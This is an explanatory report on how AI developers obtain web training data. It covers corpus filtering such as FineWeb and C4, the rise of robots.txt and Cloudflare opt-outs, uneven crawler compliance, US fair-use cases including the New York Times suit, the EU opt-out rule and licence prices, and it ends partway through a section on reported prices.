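# Concentration of High-Quality Web Data Among Well-Financed AI Developers: Effects on Competition and Training Data Diversity

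## What is high-quality web data, and how do AI developers obtain it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their knowledge from text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model processes a very large body of text, called its training corpus, and adjusts its parameters to better predict each token from the ones before it. A token is a unit of text that is, on average, somewhat shorter than an English word. The largest corpora contain trillions of tokens. Some come from books, research papers and Wikipedia, but the usual source is the public web.

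Since mid-2023, many websites, especially news sites, have forbidden AI companies from collecting their pages, and some of these sites sell access to companies that can pay. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains and warned that these restrictions would hurt academic and non-commercial AI as well as commercial AI. The wider concern is that the restrictions favour the richest developers and leave everyone else with lower-quality text. How justified this concern is depends partly on how web pages become training data.

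### From a news page to a training corpus

A crawler is a program that automatically requests web pages, much as a browser would, and stores copies of them. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers. Crawling at scale takes considerable money and skill, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) point out in *The FineWeb Datasets*, so many developers start instead from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that provides its copies of web pages for free. Filtered Common Crawl text made up 60% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

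Common Crawl's archive is large but far from complete. According to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl took two weeks and captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. Common Crawl normally copies only a random selection of each site's pages, so it may miss a given newspaper article one month and capture it the next.

Common Crawl stores the raw page, including the menus, cookie notice and advertisements as well as the article. Commercial developers mostly keep secret how they process these pages. Penedo's team, at the AI company Hugging Face, published all of its steps along with the resulting corpus, FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots.

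The team first ran a program that extracts the main text from each page. Common Crawl also supplies ready-made text files, but these kept so many menus and stock phrases that models trained on them did worse. The team then applied coarse filters to remove pages from blocklisted adult sites, pages that a language classifier did not classify as English, regardless of their quality, and repetitive or garbled text. About 36 trillion tokens remained.

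The team then removed repeated text, a step called deduplication. The same news agency report may appear on hundreds of sites. The team split each document into overlapping five-word sequences and computed 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. For two documents with similarity *s*, the probability of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 56% at 70% similarity and 98.8% at 85%. The program therefore catches nearly all lightly edited reprints but often misses thorough rewrites. It keeps one randomly chosen copy from each cluster of duplicates, so the corpus may contain an aggregator's copy of an article instead of the newspaper's, which matters once the newspaper opts out.

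Removing more duplicates did not always improve the data. When the team removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, the oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text. In the one the team examined, the remaining 10% was worse than the removed text, with more advertisements and strings of keywords. The team instead removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens, so an article that Common Crawl captured in several crawls can appear several times. A last set of rules dropped pages on which few lines end in punctuation or many lines are very short, reducing the total to 15 trillion tokens.

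C4, an older corpus, is much smaller and cruder. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes how simple rules cut a single April 2019 snapshot from 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion. Google's patent site was the largest single source, and Wikipedia and newspapers such as the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* were also among the top 25. Much of the argument about closure concerns a corpus's head domains, the websites that contribute the most tokens to it.

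### What "high quality" refers to

"High-quality web data" has several meanings, which people in this debate often conflate. Publishers mean text that somebody has edited and checked. Longpre and colleagues focus on head domains, the top 2,000 sites by token count in each of three corpora, and describe them as the most actively maintained. Many of these are news sites and encyclopedias, but the group also includes social media and forums, where users can post without an editor. A well-maintained site is therefore not necessarily an edited one, and neither maintenance nor editing guarantees that the text is true.

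Developers tend to judge text more practically, by whether a model trained on it scores well. Penedo and colleagues judged most of their steps this way, training small models that differed only in their data and comparing their scores on standard tests. This is sensible engineering, but it makes "quality" mean whatever those tests measure.

The same team filtered FineWeb further to create FineWeb-Edu. A language model, Llama 3, graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in school teaching. The team then trained a smaller classifier to predict these grades and kept only pages that scored 3 or higher, which came to 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of FineWeb. Training models on this subset rather than FineWeb raised their scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science questions. The grading instructions cover relevance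 to the curriculum, coherence and clear writing but not factual accuracy, so a clear but mistaken explanation of photosynthesis could pass. The filter might well reject an accurate report on the bond market, as business, finance and law were among the topics that made up a smaller share of the corpus after filtering.

Later work on such filters supports this. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a classifier learns to tell a hand-picked reference set from ordinary web text, then selects the text most like the reference set. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), rephrasing a text in Wikipedia's style was enough to raise its educational score and get it past the filter.

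Filters can also throw out good text. The C4 dataset excludes every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues estimated that this removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. In a sample of the excluded pages, only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual in content; others dealt with medicine, science or law. Training corpora were therefore already narrower than the web before publishers began to block AI crawlers, and any estimate of how much opt-outs reduce diversity should start from that baseline.

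### How a site keeps crawlers out

The usual instrument is robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on the website. It dates from the 1990s, when the main concern was search engines. The following example blocks GPTBot, an OpenAI crawler, and admits Googlebot, the crawler for Google Search:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. Any crawler the file does not name, including Common Crawl's CCBot, may still fetch everything. To stay out of Common Crawl's archive as well, the owner has to add the two lines for CCBot given in Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the owner leaves them out, OpenAI's own crawler is blocked, but Common Crawl still copies the pages and offers them to anyone, including OpenAI.

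Obeying robots.txt is voluntary. The large search engines do so, and Longpre and colleagues give practical reasons: the file steers crawlers away from useless pages, and site owners have less reason to fight crawlers that respect it. A site owner can use the file to state which crawlers may fetch which pages, but not how the text may be used afterwards.

Terms of service can allow research and forbid commercial use, or permit indexing but not AI training. However, lawyers write them for human readers and most crawlers ignore them, so any enforcement has to come through the courts.

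A paywall withholds the article itself from anyone who has not paid or logged in, but how well paywalls keep out crawlers is disputed. Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's executive director, writes in *Setting the Record Straight* that its crawler, CCBot, never logs in or goes behind paywalls. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, demanded in a legal letter that Common Crawl stop collecting paywalled and subscriber-only material.

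Finally, the server can refuse a crawler's requests. Of these measures directed at crawlers, this is the only one that does not depend on the crawler's cooperation, but the server must first recognise the crawler, and crawlers can give false names. According to Common Crawl's *CCBot* page, some pass themselves off as CCBot, so the page lists the network addresses that the real one uses. Common Crawl reported that participants in a workshop on AI and crawling noted that such defences had recently become popular. Counts based on robots.txt alone will miss any site that relies on these defences instead.

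### Why old copies remain

Common Crawl follows the robots.txt rules in place when it visits a site. If a newspaper blocks Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, in 2024, CCBot stops collecting new pages, but an article it copied in 2019 stays in the 2019 files. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) measured how much such text was in one corpus, FineWeb-Edu. Removing everything from sites whose robots.txt files blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025 shrank the corpus by 8%.

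Publishers can ask Common Crawl to delete their pages, with limited success. Skrenta explains that nobody can edit the archive files after publication without breaking them, so Common Crawl instead leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools. The *New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that an investigation by *The Atlantic* in November 2025 found many of them still in the archive. Skrenta denies having misled publishers and says Common Crawl never presented removal as instant or complete. Since September 2025, Common Crawl has also published a list of the legal opt-out requests it receives, which it says many of its users did not know about (Common Crawl, 2025).

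Removing every page of a closed site from a corpus does not remove all of the site's text. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a long passage (a 50-gram) with articles from the *New York Times* website. These documents made up 0.354% of the original corpus and 0.267% of the cleaned one, so three quarters of the overlap remained, much of it in reprints on other sites.

An opt-out therefore mostly affects articles published after it takes effect. A new developer can still download the newspaper's older pages from the archive, as its established rivals did. The newer articles are harder to obtain, and a developer that pays the newspaper for access would have an advantage there.

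### The argument in five links

The case for concern is a chain of claims:

1. Good sites close themselves to AI crawlers.
2. Their owners sell access.
3. Only large developers can afford to buy it.
4. The corpora of other developers become narrower.
5. The models trained on those corpora become less accurate.

Each link needs its own evidence because each can fail while the others hold. Sites might block crawlers and sell to nobody. Large and small developers would then lose the same text, which would harm diversity but not competition. Prices might be low enough for small firms, in which case the third link fails. A corpus might lose thousands of sites but change little in substance if reprints and other sources carry the same information. An audit of robots.txt files is the best evidence for the first link, but it doesn't measure prices, and a list of signed contracts doesn't show what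 a model gets wrong.

The last link, from opt-outs to less accurate models, holds only if worse text replaces what was removed, or if the missing facts were too rare elsewhere in the corpus for the model to learn them. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on training data, states the usual reasoning: factual errors in the training text resurface as false statements in the model's output. That reasoning is about including bad text, so it doesn't show that removing good text has the same effect.

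## How much of the web has been closed to AI crawlers, and by whom?

Few websites opt out of AI training, but those that do include many of the largest sources of text. In October 2026, between 0.7% and 3.8% of websites in five European countries opted out. By April 2024, among the domains that contributed the most text to three training corpora, sites that supplied 20% to 33% of the tokens had blocked at least one AI crawler.

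### The surge of 2023 and 2024

The higher figure comes from Longpre and colleagues, whose audit remains the baseline for later work. They examined three corpora made from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), whose combined head domains came to about 3,950 sites. For comparison, they drew 10,000 domains at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three corpora. They used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to collect monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

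A token counts as restricted here if its site fully blocked a crawler from at least one of seven organisations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The restricted share of tokens in the three corpora rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Over the same year, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in the head domains, and from 3% to nearly 45% among news sites in that group.

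The rise began right after OpenAI introduced GPTBot and Google introduced Google-Extended. Google-Extended is a robots.txt name rather than a separate crawler. Site owners can use it to refuse AI training while Googlebot continues to index their pages for search. Most of the sites that moved to a full block already had some restrictions, such as directories they asked crawlers to avoid.

This measure counts a site as restricted even if it blocks only OpenAI. Rates for individual crawlers were lower and varied widely. In C4's head domains, full blocks covered 25.9% of tokens for OpenAI's crawlers, 13.3% each for Anthropic's and Common Crawl's, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler, 4.9% for Cohere's and 4.1% for Meta's, compared with 1.0% for Google Search. Longpre and colleagues suspect that many site owners did not know of the smaller developers or could not keep their lists up to date. Owners of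 4.5% of sites got the name wrong, blocking "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but not its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

In 2024, a little-known developer with its own crawler was blocked far less often than OpenAI, which is evidence against the idea that closure hurts small firms most. A small developer that relied on Common Crawl was worse off, because many site owners blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, to keep their pages from reaching other companies.

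Terms of service were far more restrictive than robots.txt. Between 45% and 55% of the tokens in the three corpora came from sites whose terms limited the use of their data, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points for C4 and 30 for RefinedWeb. Many of the clauses forbid crawling in general, commercial use or competing services, and have little to do with AI. Terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024.

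Extending the trend by a year, Longpre and colleagues forecast that by April 2025 robots.txt files would close a further 2 to 4 percentage points of the whole corpora and 7 to 11 points of the head domains, and that terms of service would restrict another 6 to 10 points of the whole corpora.

### Slower growth, and some reversals

*Somesite I Used To Crawl*, a later study by Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), casts doubt on the steep part of that forecast. It followed 40,455 sites that stayed among the 100,000 most popular from October 2022 to October 2024. After an initial surge, 12% to 14% of the very largest sites and 8% to 10% of the rest fully blocked at least one AI crawler by name. Growth then slowed, apart from a second rise after August 2024, around the time of the EU's AI Act. Among the very largest sites, the share fell slightly at the end of the period.

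This is an indirect test, because the sample ranks sites by popularity rather than tokens and probably has a smaller share of news sites than the head domains. Liu's team also estimated that the program behind the earlier audit misread about 10% of robots.txt files and so missed many blocks. Longpre's team has since corrected the program, but the 2024 figures may be somewhat low.

Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their blocks on GPTBot, some of them for commercial reasons. Many belong to publishers that had announced licence deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast, Dotdash Meredith and Stack Exchange. More than ten sites owned by Future PLC dropped the block in May 2024 and left the rest of their robots.txt files unchanged, but Future's chief executive said in August 2024 that the company had no partnership with OpenAI.

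A fall in the number of blocks can therefore mean that one developer has bought access while the site stays closed to others. This may partly explain why GPTBot is both the AI crawler that sites most often block by name and the one they most often admit by name, according to Cloudflare data cited by *terms.txt* (2026). Other owners want AI systems to read their sites. The 79 sites that explicitly admitted GPTBot in Liu's sample included online shops and popular right-wing misinformation sites. Consistent with this, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do.

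### Opt-outs that nobody at the site chose

Studies of popular sites and corpus sources leave out most of the web. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, instead counted opt-outs across whole national domains. In October 2026 he crawled all the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains on lists drawn mainly from Common Crawl, and 3,445,751 sites responded. He counted a site as opting out if its robots.txt file barred a named AI crawler from the whole site, or if the site carried another machine-readable or written refusal of AI training. By this definition, 45,837 sites (1.3%) opted out, with rates ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

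Most of the Czech opt-outs trace back to Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops and writes their robots.txt files. Its default setting allows search but refuses AI training. Lawenda checked archived files from 25 shops and found that the line with this setting had appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026. About 60% of Czech Shoptet shops now have it. If none of them would have opted out otherwise, the Czech opt-out rate without Shoptet would be 0.84%, close to the German rate.

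Across the five countries, defaults set by platforms and hosting companies account for 15% to 78% of opt-outs. Settings that are on by default cover 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while settings that owners must switch on cover at most 2.1%. The number of opt-outs is therefore a poor guide to what developers lose, because thousands of online shops can block crawlers at once without removing much besides product descriptions.

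Other people want to opt out but have no way to. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, recruited largely through professional networks, and found that 97% wanted a way to block AI crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. They also examined 1,182 artists' websites, over three quarters of which used one of eight hosting services. Only the paid version of Wix let artists edit robots.txt freely, and none of its users in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a simple switch to block AI crawlers, which 17% of its artists had turned on. Carbonmade blocked AI crawlers for everyone. The low opt-out rate among small sites is therefore weak evidence that their owners agree to AI training.

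Lawenda's national lists also undercount opt-outs, because sites that block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, rarely get onto them. To measure the effect, he drew 10,000 domains at random from the public register of all Slovak domains. Of the 7,787 that responded, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so the list missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs. Sites that block CCBot account for the difference. The other four registries do not publish their lists, so the gap there is unknown, but their rates are probably too low as well. Longpre's audit is less affected because its newest corpus ends in June 2023, before the wave of blocking began.

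### Why the shares differ so much

The same set of blocks can produce very different percentages depending on what is counted. Suppose a corpus draws on 10,000 sites: 100 large ones with 1,000 pages each and 9,900 small ones with 100 pages each. If 30 of the large sites and 99 of the small ones opt out, then 30% of the large sites have closed, but only 1.3% of all sites and 3.7% of all pages.

The largest web sources in training corpora are the most likely to restrict crawlers. Longpre and colleagues found restrictive robots.txt rules on 38.4% of the 100 largest sources, 26.5% of the 2,000 largest and 3.4% of randomly chosen ones. Half of the top 2,000 are news sites or periodicals, compared with 5% of the random sample, and a quarter have a paywall, compared with under 2%. Publishers that sell subscriptions or advertising lose income if people read a chatbot's answer instead of the article.

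Popular sites also opted out more often. In Lawenda's data, sites on a widely used popularity list were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to opt out as unranked ones. Of the 131 German sites in the global top 10,000, 31.3% opted out.

By contrast, companies that want attention rarely block training crawlers. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the robots.txt files of 569 start-ups, mostly sellers of software to other businesses. Only 3.2% blocked a training crawler, and 82% did not mention AI crawlers. The team's company sells measurements of how visible firms are in AI answers, but the researchers drew their sample at random and fixed their counting rules in advance.

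| Sites counted | Date | What counts as closed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head domains of three corpora (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | Full block on at least one of seven organisations | 20–33% of tokens |
| The whole of the same corpora (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | Same | 5–7% of tokens |
| 2,551 of the most popular sites (Liu and colleagues) | After the 2023 surge | Full block on at least one AI crawler by name | 12–14% of sites |
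| Software and finance start-ups (Mehri and colleagues) | October 2026 | Block on at least one training crawler | 3.2% of sites |
| Listed sites in five countries (Lawenda) | October 2026 | Any of several forms of opt-out | 0.70–3.82% of sites |

Blocking also varies by crawler. In late summer 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully blocked GPTBot and 4.0% blocked Googlebot (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*).

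Counting tokens measures the effect on training data better than counting sites, though it treats an investigative report the same as a product listing of equal length. The 20% to 33% is the share of the head's text that comes from sites that have since refused at least one developer. It is not the share that has disappeared from corpora, because Common Crawl's archive keeps old copies.

### Cloudflare and blocks outside robots.txt

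These counts rely mainly on what sites publish, but many sites block crawlers by refusing their requests. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites under an ordinary browser's name and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. At least 14% refused requests made under the Anthropic names. Only 35 of those 1,433 sites also named the two crawlers in robots.txt, so a count based on robots.txt files would have missed nearly all of them.

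Cloudflare has made such refusals much easier. Its network sits between websites and their visitors, and *Your site, your rules*, by Cloudflare employees Lee and Becker, reports that more than 20% of web domains use it. According to The Decoder, Cloudflare's customers have been able to block AI crawlers with one click since July 2024. Since July 2025, the company has asked the owners of new domains whether they want to block them.

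In July 2026 Cloudflare announced a stricter default. From 15 September, it would block training crawlers and AI agents acting for users from pages with advertisements on new domains. eWeek's *Deadline Set* reported that the change would also cover existing free-plan customers who had not adjusted their settings. Under the July plan, Cloudflare would also turn away Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot from any site that had chosen to block training, because Google, Apple and Microsoft use these crawlers for both search and training. Such a site would then have risked disappearing from search results.

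Before the deadline, Cloudflare dropped its plan to block Googlebot on sites that refuse AI training. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, describes the replacement, a setting called "Disallow AI Training". When an owner selects it, Cloudflare blocks crawlers that only collect training data, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. It still admits the search crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft, but adds a request to robots.txt that they not train on the pages. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents this as a shared model with the three companies. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, reports that Google and Apple already honour such requests and that Microsoft aims to support the new rule in early 2027. Owners can still keep out all three crawlers with the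 "Block" setting, but they then lose search as well.

The same setting therefore blocks OpenAI's training crawler but relies on Google to keep a promise. Mixed-purpose crawlers like Google's account for over 36% of crawler activity, according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*.

Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training. If these sites are typical of the more than 20% of domains that use Cloudflare, the customers that block training would alone make up over 3% of all domains, which is near the top of Lawenda's range for opt-outs of every kind. Yet Lawenda found Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt file on only 0.32% to 2.09% of the sites it serves in his five countries. Those countries may differ from Cloudflare's customers as a whole, but he also notes that blocks inside such a network don't appear in the files he collected. Much more of the web is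 probably closed than robots.txt counts suggest, and only Cloudflare and similar companies have the data to measure the difference.

### Which crawlers obey

The best-known training crawlers mostly respect robots.txt. Liu and colleagues set up two small websites whose robots.txt files disallowed AI crawlers and monitored them from September 2024 to March 2025. Seven of the nine AI crawlers that visited complied, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and Meta's crawler. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file but ignored it. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages at a user's request, visited once without fetching the file.

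Tools that fetch pages for chatbot users did much worse. The team prompted 23 such tools, made by outside companies for use within ChatGPT, to visit the test sites, and 20 never checked robots.txt. The built-in assistants of ChatGPT and Meta both obeyed it in the same test.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied a far larger set of crawlers and found less consistent compliance. They analysed 40 days of visits by 130 self-identified bots to 36 websites at their own institution, Duke University. On one busy site, they tested three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. Compliance fell as the rules tightened. Crawlers for AI search rarely checked the file, while those collecting AI training data ranked in the middle for compliance, below the tools that marketers use to study search rankings. Some of the apparent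 violations may have come from other bots using a compliant crawler's name.

The two studies are compatible because Liu's team tested a handful of major crawlers, while Kim's team averaged over many obscure ones. But both studies cover only a small number of websites, and a commercial publisher may attract more persistent crawlers than a university does.

Most figures from publishers' sites come from TollBit, which sells publishers tools for controlling and charging AI bots and so has an interest in the problem. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* found that 13.26% of AI bot requests went against robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% earlier. Digiday reported that the figure had reached 30% by the fourth quarter. These figures include both training crawlers and bots that fetch pages to answer a user's question, and the second group may explain much of the rise. In Europe in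 the first half of 2026, about 15% of page-fetching agents reached pages that sites had disallowed, according to TollBit figures reported by PPC Land. Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that the AI search firm Perplexity had fetched pages from sites that had refused its declared crawler.

This uneven compliance affects competition because an opt-out most affects the developers that respect it. The large American companies whose training crawlers passed Liu's test are also among those best able to pay for a licence. A small developer that obeys the same rules loses the text and may have no affordable way to get it back. A developer of any size that ignores the rules loses little unless the site's server identifies and blocks its crawler.

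Developers can also buy text without dealing with the publisher. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, describes data brokers that copy web content on a large scale and resell it to AI companies, advertising agencies, investment firms and other publishers. One estimate he cites puts this market at about $1 billion, very little of which reaches the newsrooms that produced the material. He describes the trade mainly as a source of current information for AI answers, so his account is less relevant to pretraining. Still, the trade gives companies without licence deals access to recent articles, and it weakens publishers' bargaining position when they negotiate the price of direct access with developers.

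## Must developers pay for web data, and what do they pay?

US courts have not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted text without paying for it, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 5 November 2026). European Union law is clearer, allowing developers to copy public web pages for free unless the owner has opted out, in which case they need permission. In Europe, developers therefore have to pay for text from sites that have opted out. Paying is still a choice in the United States, though developers who don't pay risk being sued.

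Known prices run from $5,000 for a single book to about $60 million a year for Reddit's posts. Most contracts keep the price secret.

### Fair use in the US courts

The American dispute is about whether training counts as fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, especially whether it is "transformative" (serves a new purpose); the kind of work copied; how much the copier took; and the effect on the market for the original. If training is fair use, the developer owes the copyright owner nothing for it, even if the owner objected.

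In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors, that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that another judge approved the $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026. Anthropic will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them.

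Anthropic agreed to pay that sum for using pirate sites, not for training on the books. Under Alsup's ruling, it could lawfully have bought one copy of each book, scanned it and trained on it. It is uncertain how the ruling applies to web pages. Fetching a public page is unlike downloading from a pirate site. Bypassing a paywall or a server's block is more like it, but the case did not involve a crawler that did this.

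Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta* the same week, but on the narrower ground that the authors had offered too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He thought a better-prepared case could succeed on a theory called market dilution, in which a model trained on an author's books helps people produce a flood of competing books, which reduces the author's sales even if none of them copies a sentence. Alsup had rejected the same idea. Each judge ruled on the record of his own case, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes, so neither decision settles the matter for news sites. A chatbot that summarises the day's events arguably competes more directly with a newspaper than with a novel.

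Both judges refused to count lost training fees as market harm. They found the argument circular, because an author is entitled to a training fee only if training is not fair use. Publishers hope to answer this objection by pointing to the contracts that developers have already signed. If other courts accept this argument, every licence deal will make it harder for the next developer to train for free.

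### A rival that could not buy a licence

The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner, in a case about a much simpler system. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit on 29 September that Ross had not made fair use of headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Headnotes are short summaries by Westlaw's editors of the legal points in a court opinion.

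Ross, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language questions with passages from about 10 million public court opinions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The memo writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passages were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the same headnote. So Ross's system learned from the judgement of Westlaw's editors as well as their wording.

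*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the court's reasoning. Ross argued that its use was transformative because its customers never saw a headnote. The court called the use "minimally transformative, at best", since both companies used headnotes to help people find relevant law. Ross could have written its questions from the free court opinions, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying". Ross took only 0.08% of Westlaw's headnotes, but this did not help its case because each headnote is a complete work. On the fourth factor, the court found market harm because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

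The court stressed that Ross's system generated no text, but copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested almost immediately in pending AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. That reasoning would apply more naturally to a developer that trains on a publisher's articles to sell a rival news service than to a maker of general-purpose assistants.

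Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use* summarises Thomson Reuters's arguments that it had refused Ross a licence and that Ross's copying had harmed an emerging market for AI training data. The refusal may be the most troubling fact in the case for competition, because Ross could not have bought the headnotes from a company that did not want to sell them to a competitor. If courts extend the ruling to generative AI, some owners of valuable text could use copyright to keep rivals out as well as to charge them.

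### The New York Times case

The most important case for web data is still undecided. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and a federal court in New York is hearing the case together with cases from several other news publishers. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2 November 2026) reported that the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works and that the parties were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a trial.

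The possible damages explain why a developer might pay for a licence it may not need. US law normally sets a minimum of $750 for each infringed work. If all 10.8 million works qualified and the court counted each separately, as the publishers want, the minimum would be $8.1 billion.

PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises the publishers' brief of 23 October. The publishers argue that training and retrieval both share the articles' original purpose of delivering news to readers, and that OpenAI and Microsoft copied the articles whole. They also argue that the companies lacked a justification, because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news content to generalise.

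That last argument follows the logic of the Ross ruling, in which copying for convenience counted against the copier. It is awkward for publishers that also want a high price for their archives. The argument concerns a model's general abilities, and a model might reason just as well without news articles but know fewer facts about recent events.

The publishers in the case also deny that they gave OpenAI an implied licence, meaning permission that a court infers from their conduct. They argue that copyright is not an "opt out" regime and that they objected anyway, through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. If the court found an implied licence, a site that had never blocked crawlers might count as having agreed to the copying, and robots.txt would gain a legal importance it has so far lacked in American copyright law.

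On 1 September 2026 the US Justice Department supported OpenAI by telling the court that training language models on copyrighted works is fair use. Sag (2026), a law professor who filed his own brief in favour of fair use, explains in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that the department distinguishes training from any infringing text that a model later produces. The department also argued that requiring "paid licensing" would put US AI companies at a competitive disadvantage, as Albanese (2026) reports in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*. The filing surprised key agencies, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026) in *Scoop*, and the judge is free to disagree with it.

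Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked on 29 October to file a brief supporting neither side. It argued that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. If the judge agrees, developers could train for free on any page they can lawfully access but might have to pay to reproduce it in answers.

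Even a complete victory for OpenAI would not give developers access to sites that block crawlers, because fair use is a defence against a copyright claim and does not oblige a newspaper to let a crawler in. A licence gives the developer new articles and usually the archive, often in a cleaner form than a crawler can get, along with protection from a lawsuit and sometimes the right to display text in answers. A ruling for OpenAI would reduce the value of the legal protection but not of the other benefits. Prices might fall, but publishers would have more reason to block crawlers, since blocking would be their main remaining source of bargaining power.

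### The European opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text or other data. One lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot opt out. The other lets everyone else, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works to mine them for any purpose, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For material published online, the owner must make the reservation in an appropriate form, such as a machine-readable one.

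A valid opt-out therefore ends the free permission and leaves the developer to negotiate. It is less clear which opt-outs are valid, especially those in terms of service. In 2024, in the photographer Robert Kneschke's case against LAION, a non-profit that publishes datasets for AI, the Hamburg Regional Court suggested that terms in plain language might be enough, because software can now interpret them. The appeal court held in December 2025 that the terms, which dated from 2021, had not been machine-readable by the standards of that time. Whether such terms are valid greatly affects how much text is closed in Europe, because terms of service restricted far more of the tokens in Longpre's audit than robots.txt files did.

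The EU's AI Act extends the rule to developers based elsewhere. Since August 2025, companies that place new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. According to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the training took place. The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some of its documentation duties but not from this one. A small team that gives its model away must therefore respect the same opt-outs as OpenAI, but has no sales revenue to pay for the text that owners have withheld.

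The opt-out rule does not require developers to buy licences, because they can leave out text from sites that opt out. Over 96% of the sites that Lawenda crawled in five EU countries had not opted out. The directive also lets developers keep copies for as long as mining requires, but it does not specify whether a newspaper's opt-out in 2024 covers a new model trained on a copy from 2019.

### Reported prices

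*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) contains the fullest public list of prices. It documents 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025, using announcements, company filings and press reports. The text deals below come from that list, and their figures vary widely in reliability.

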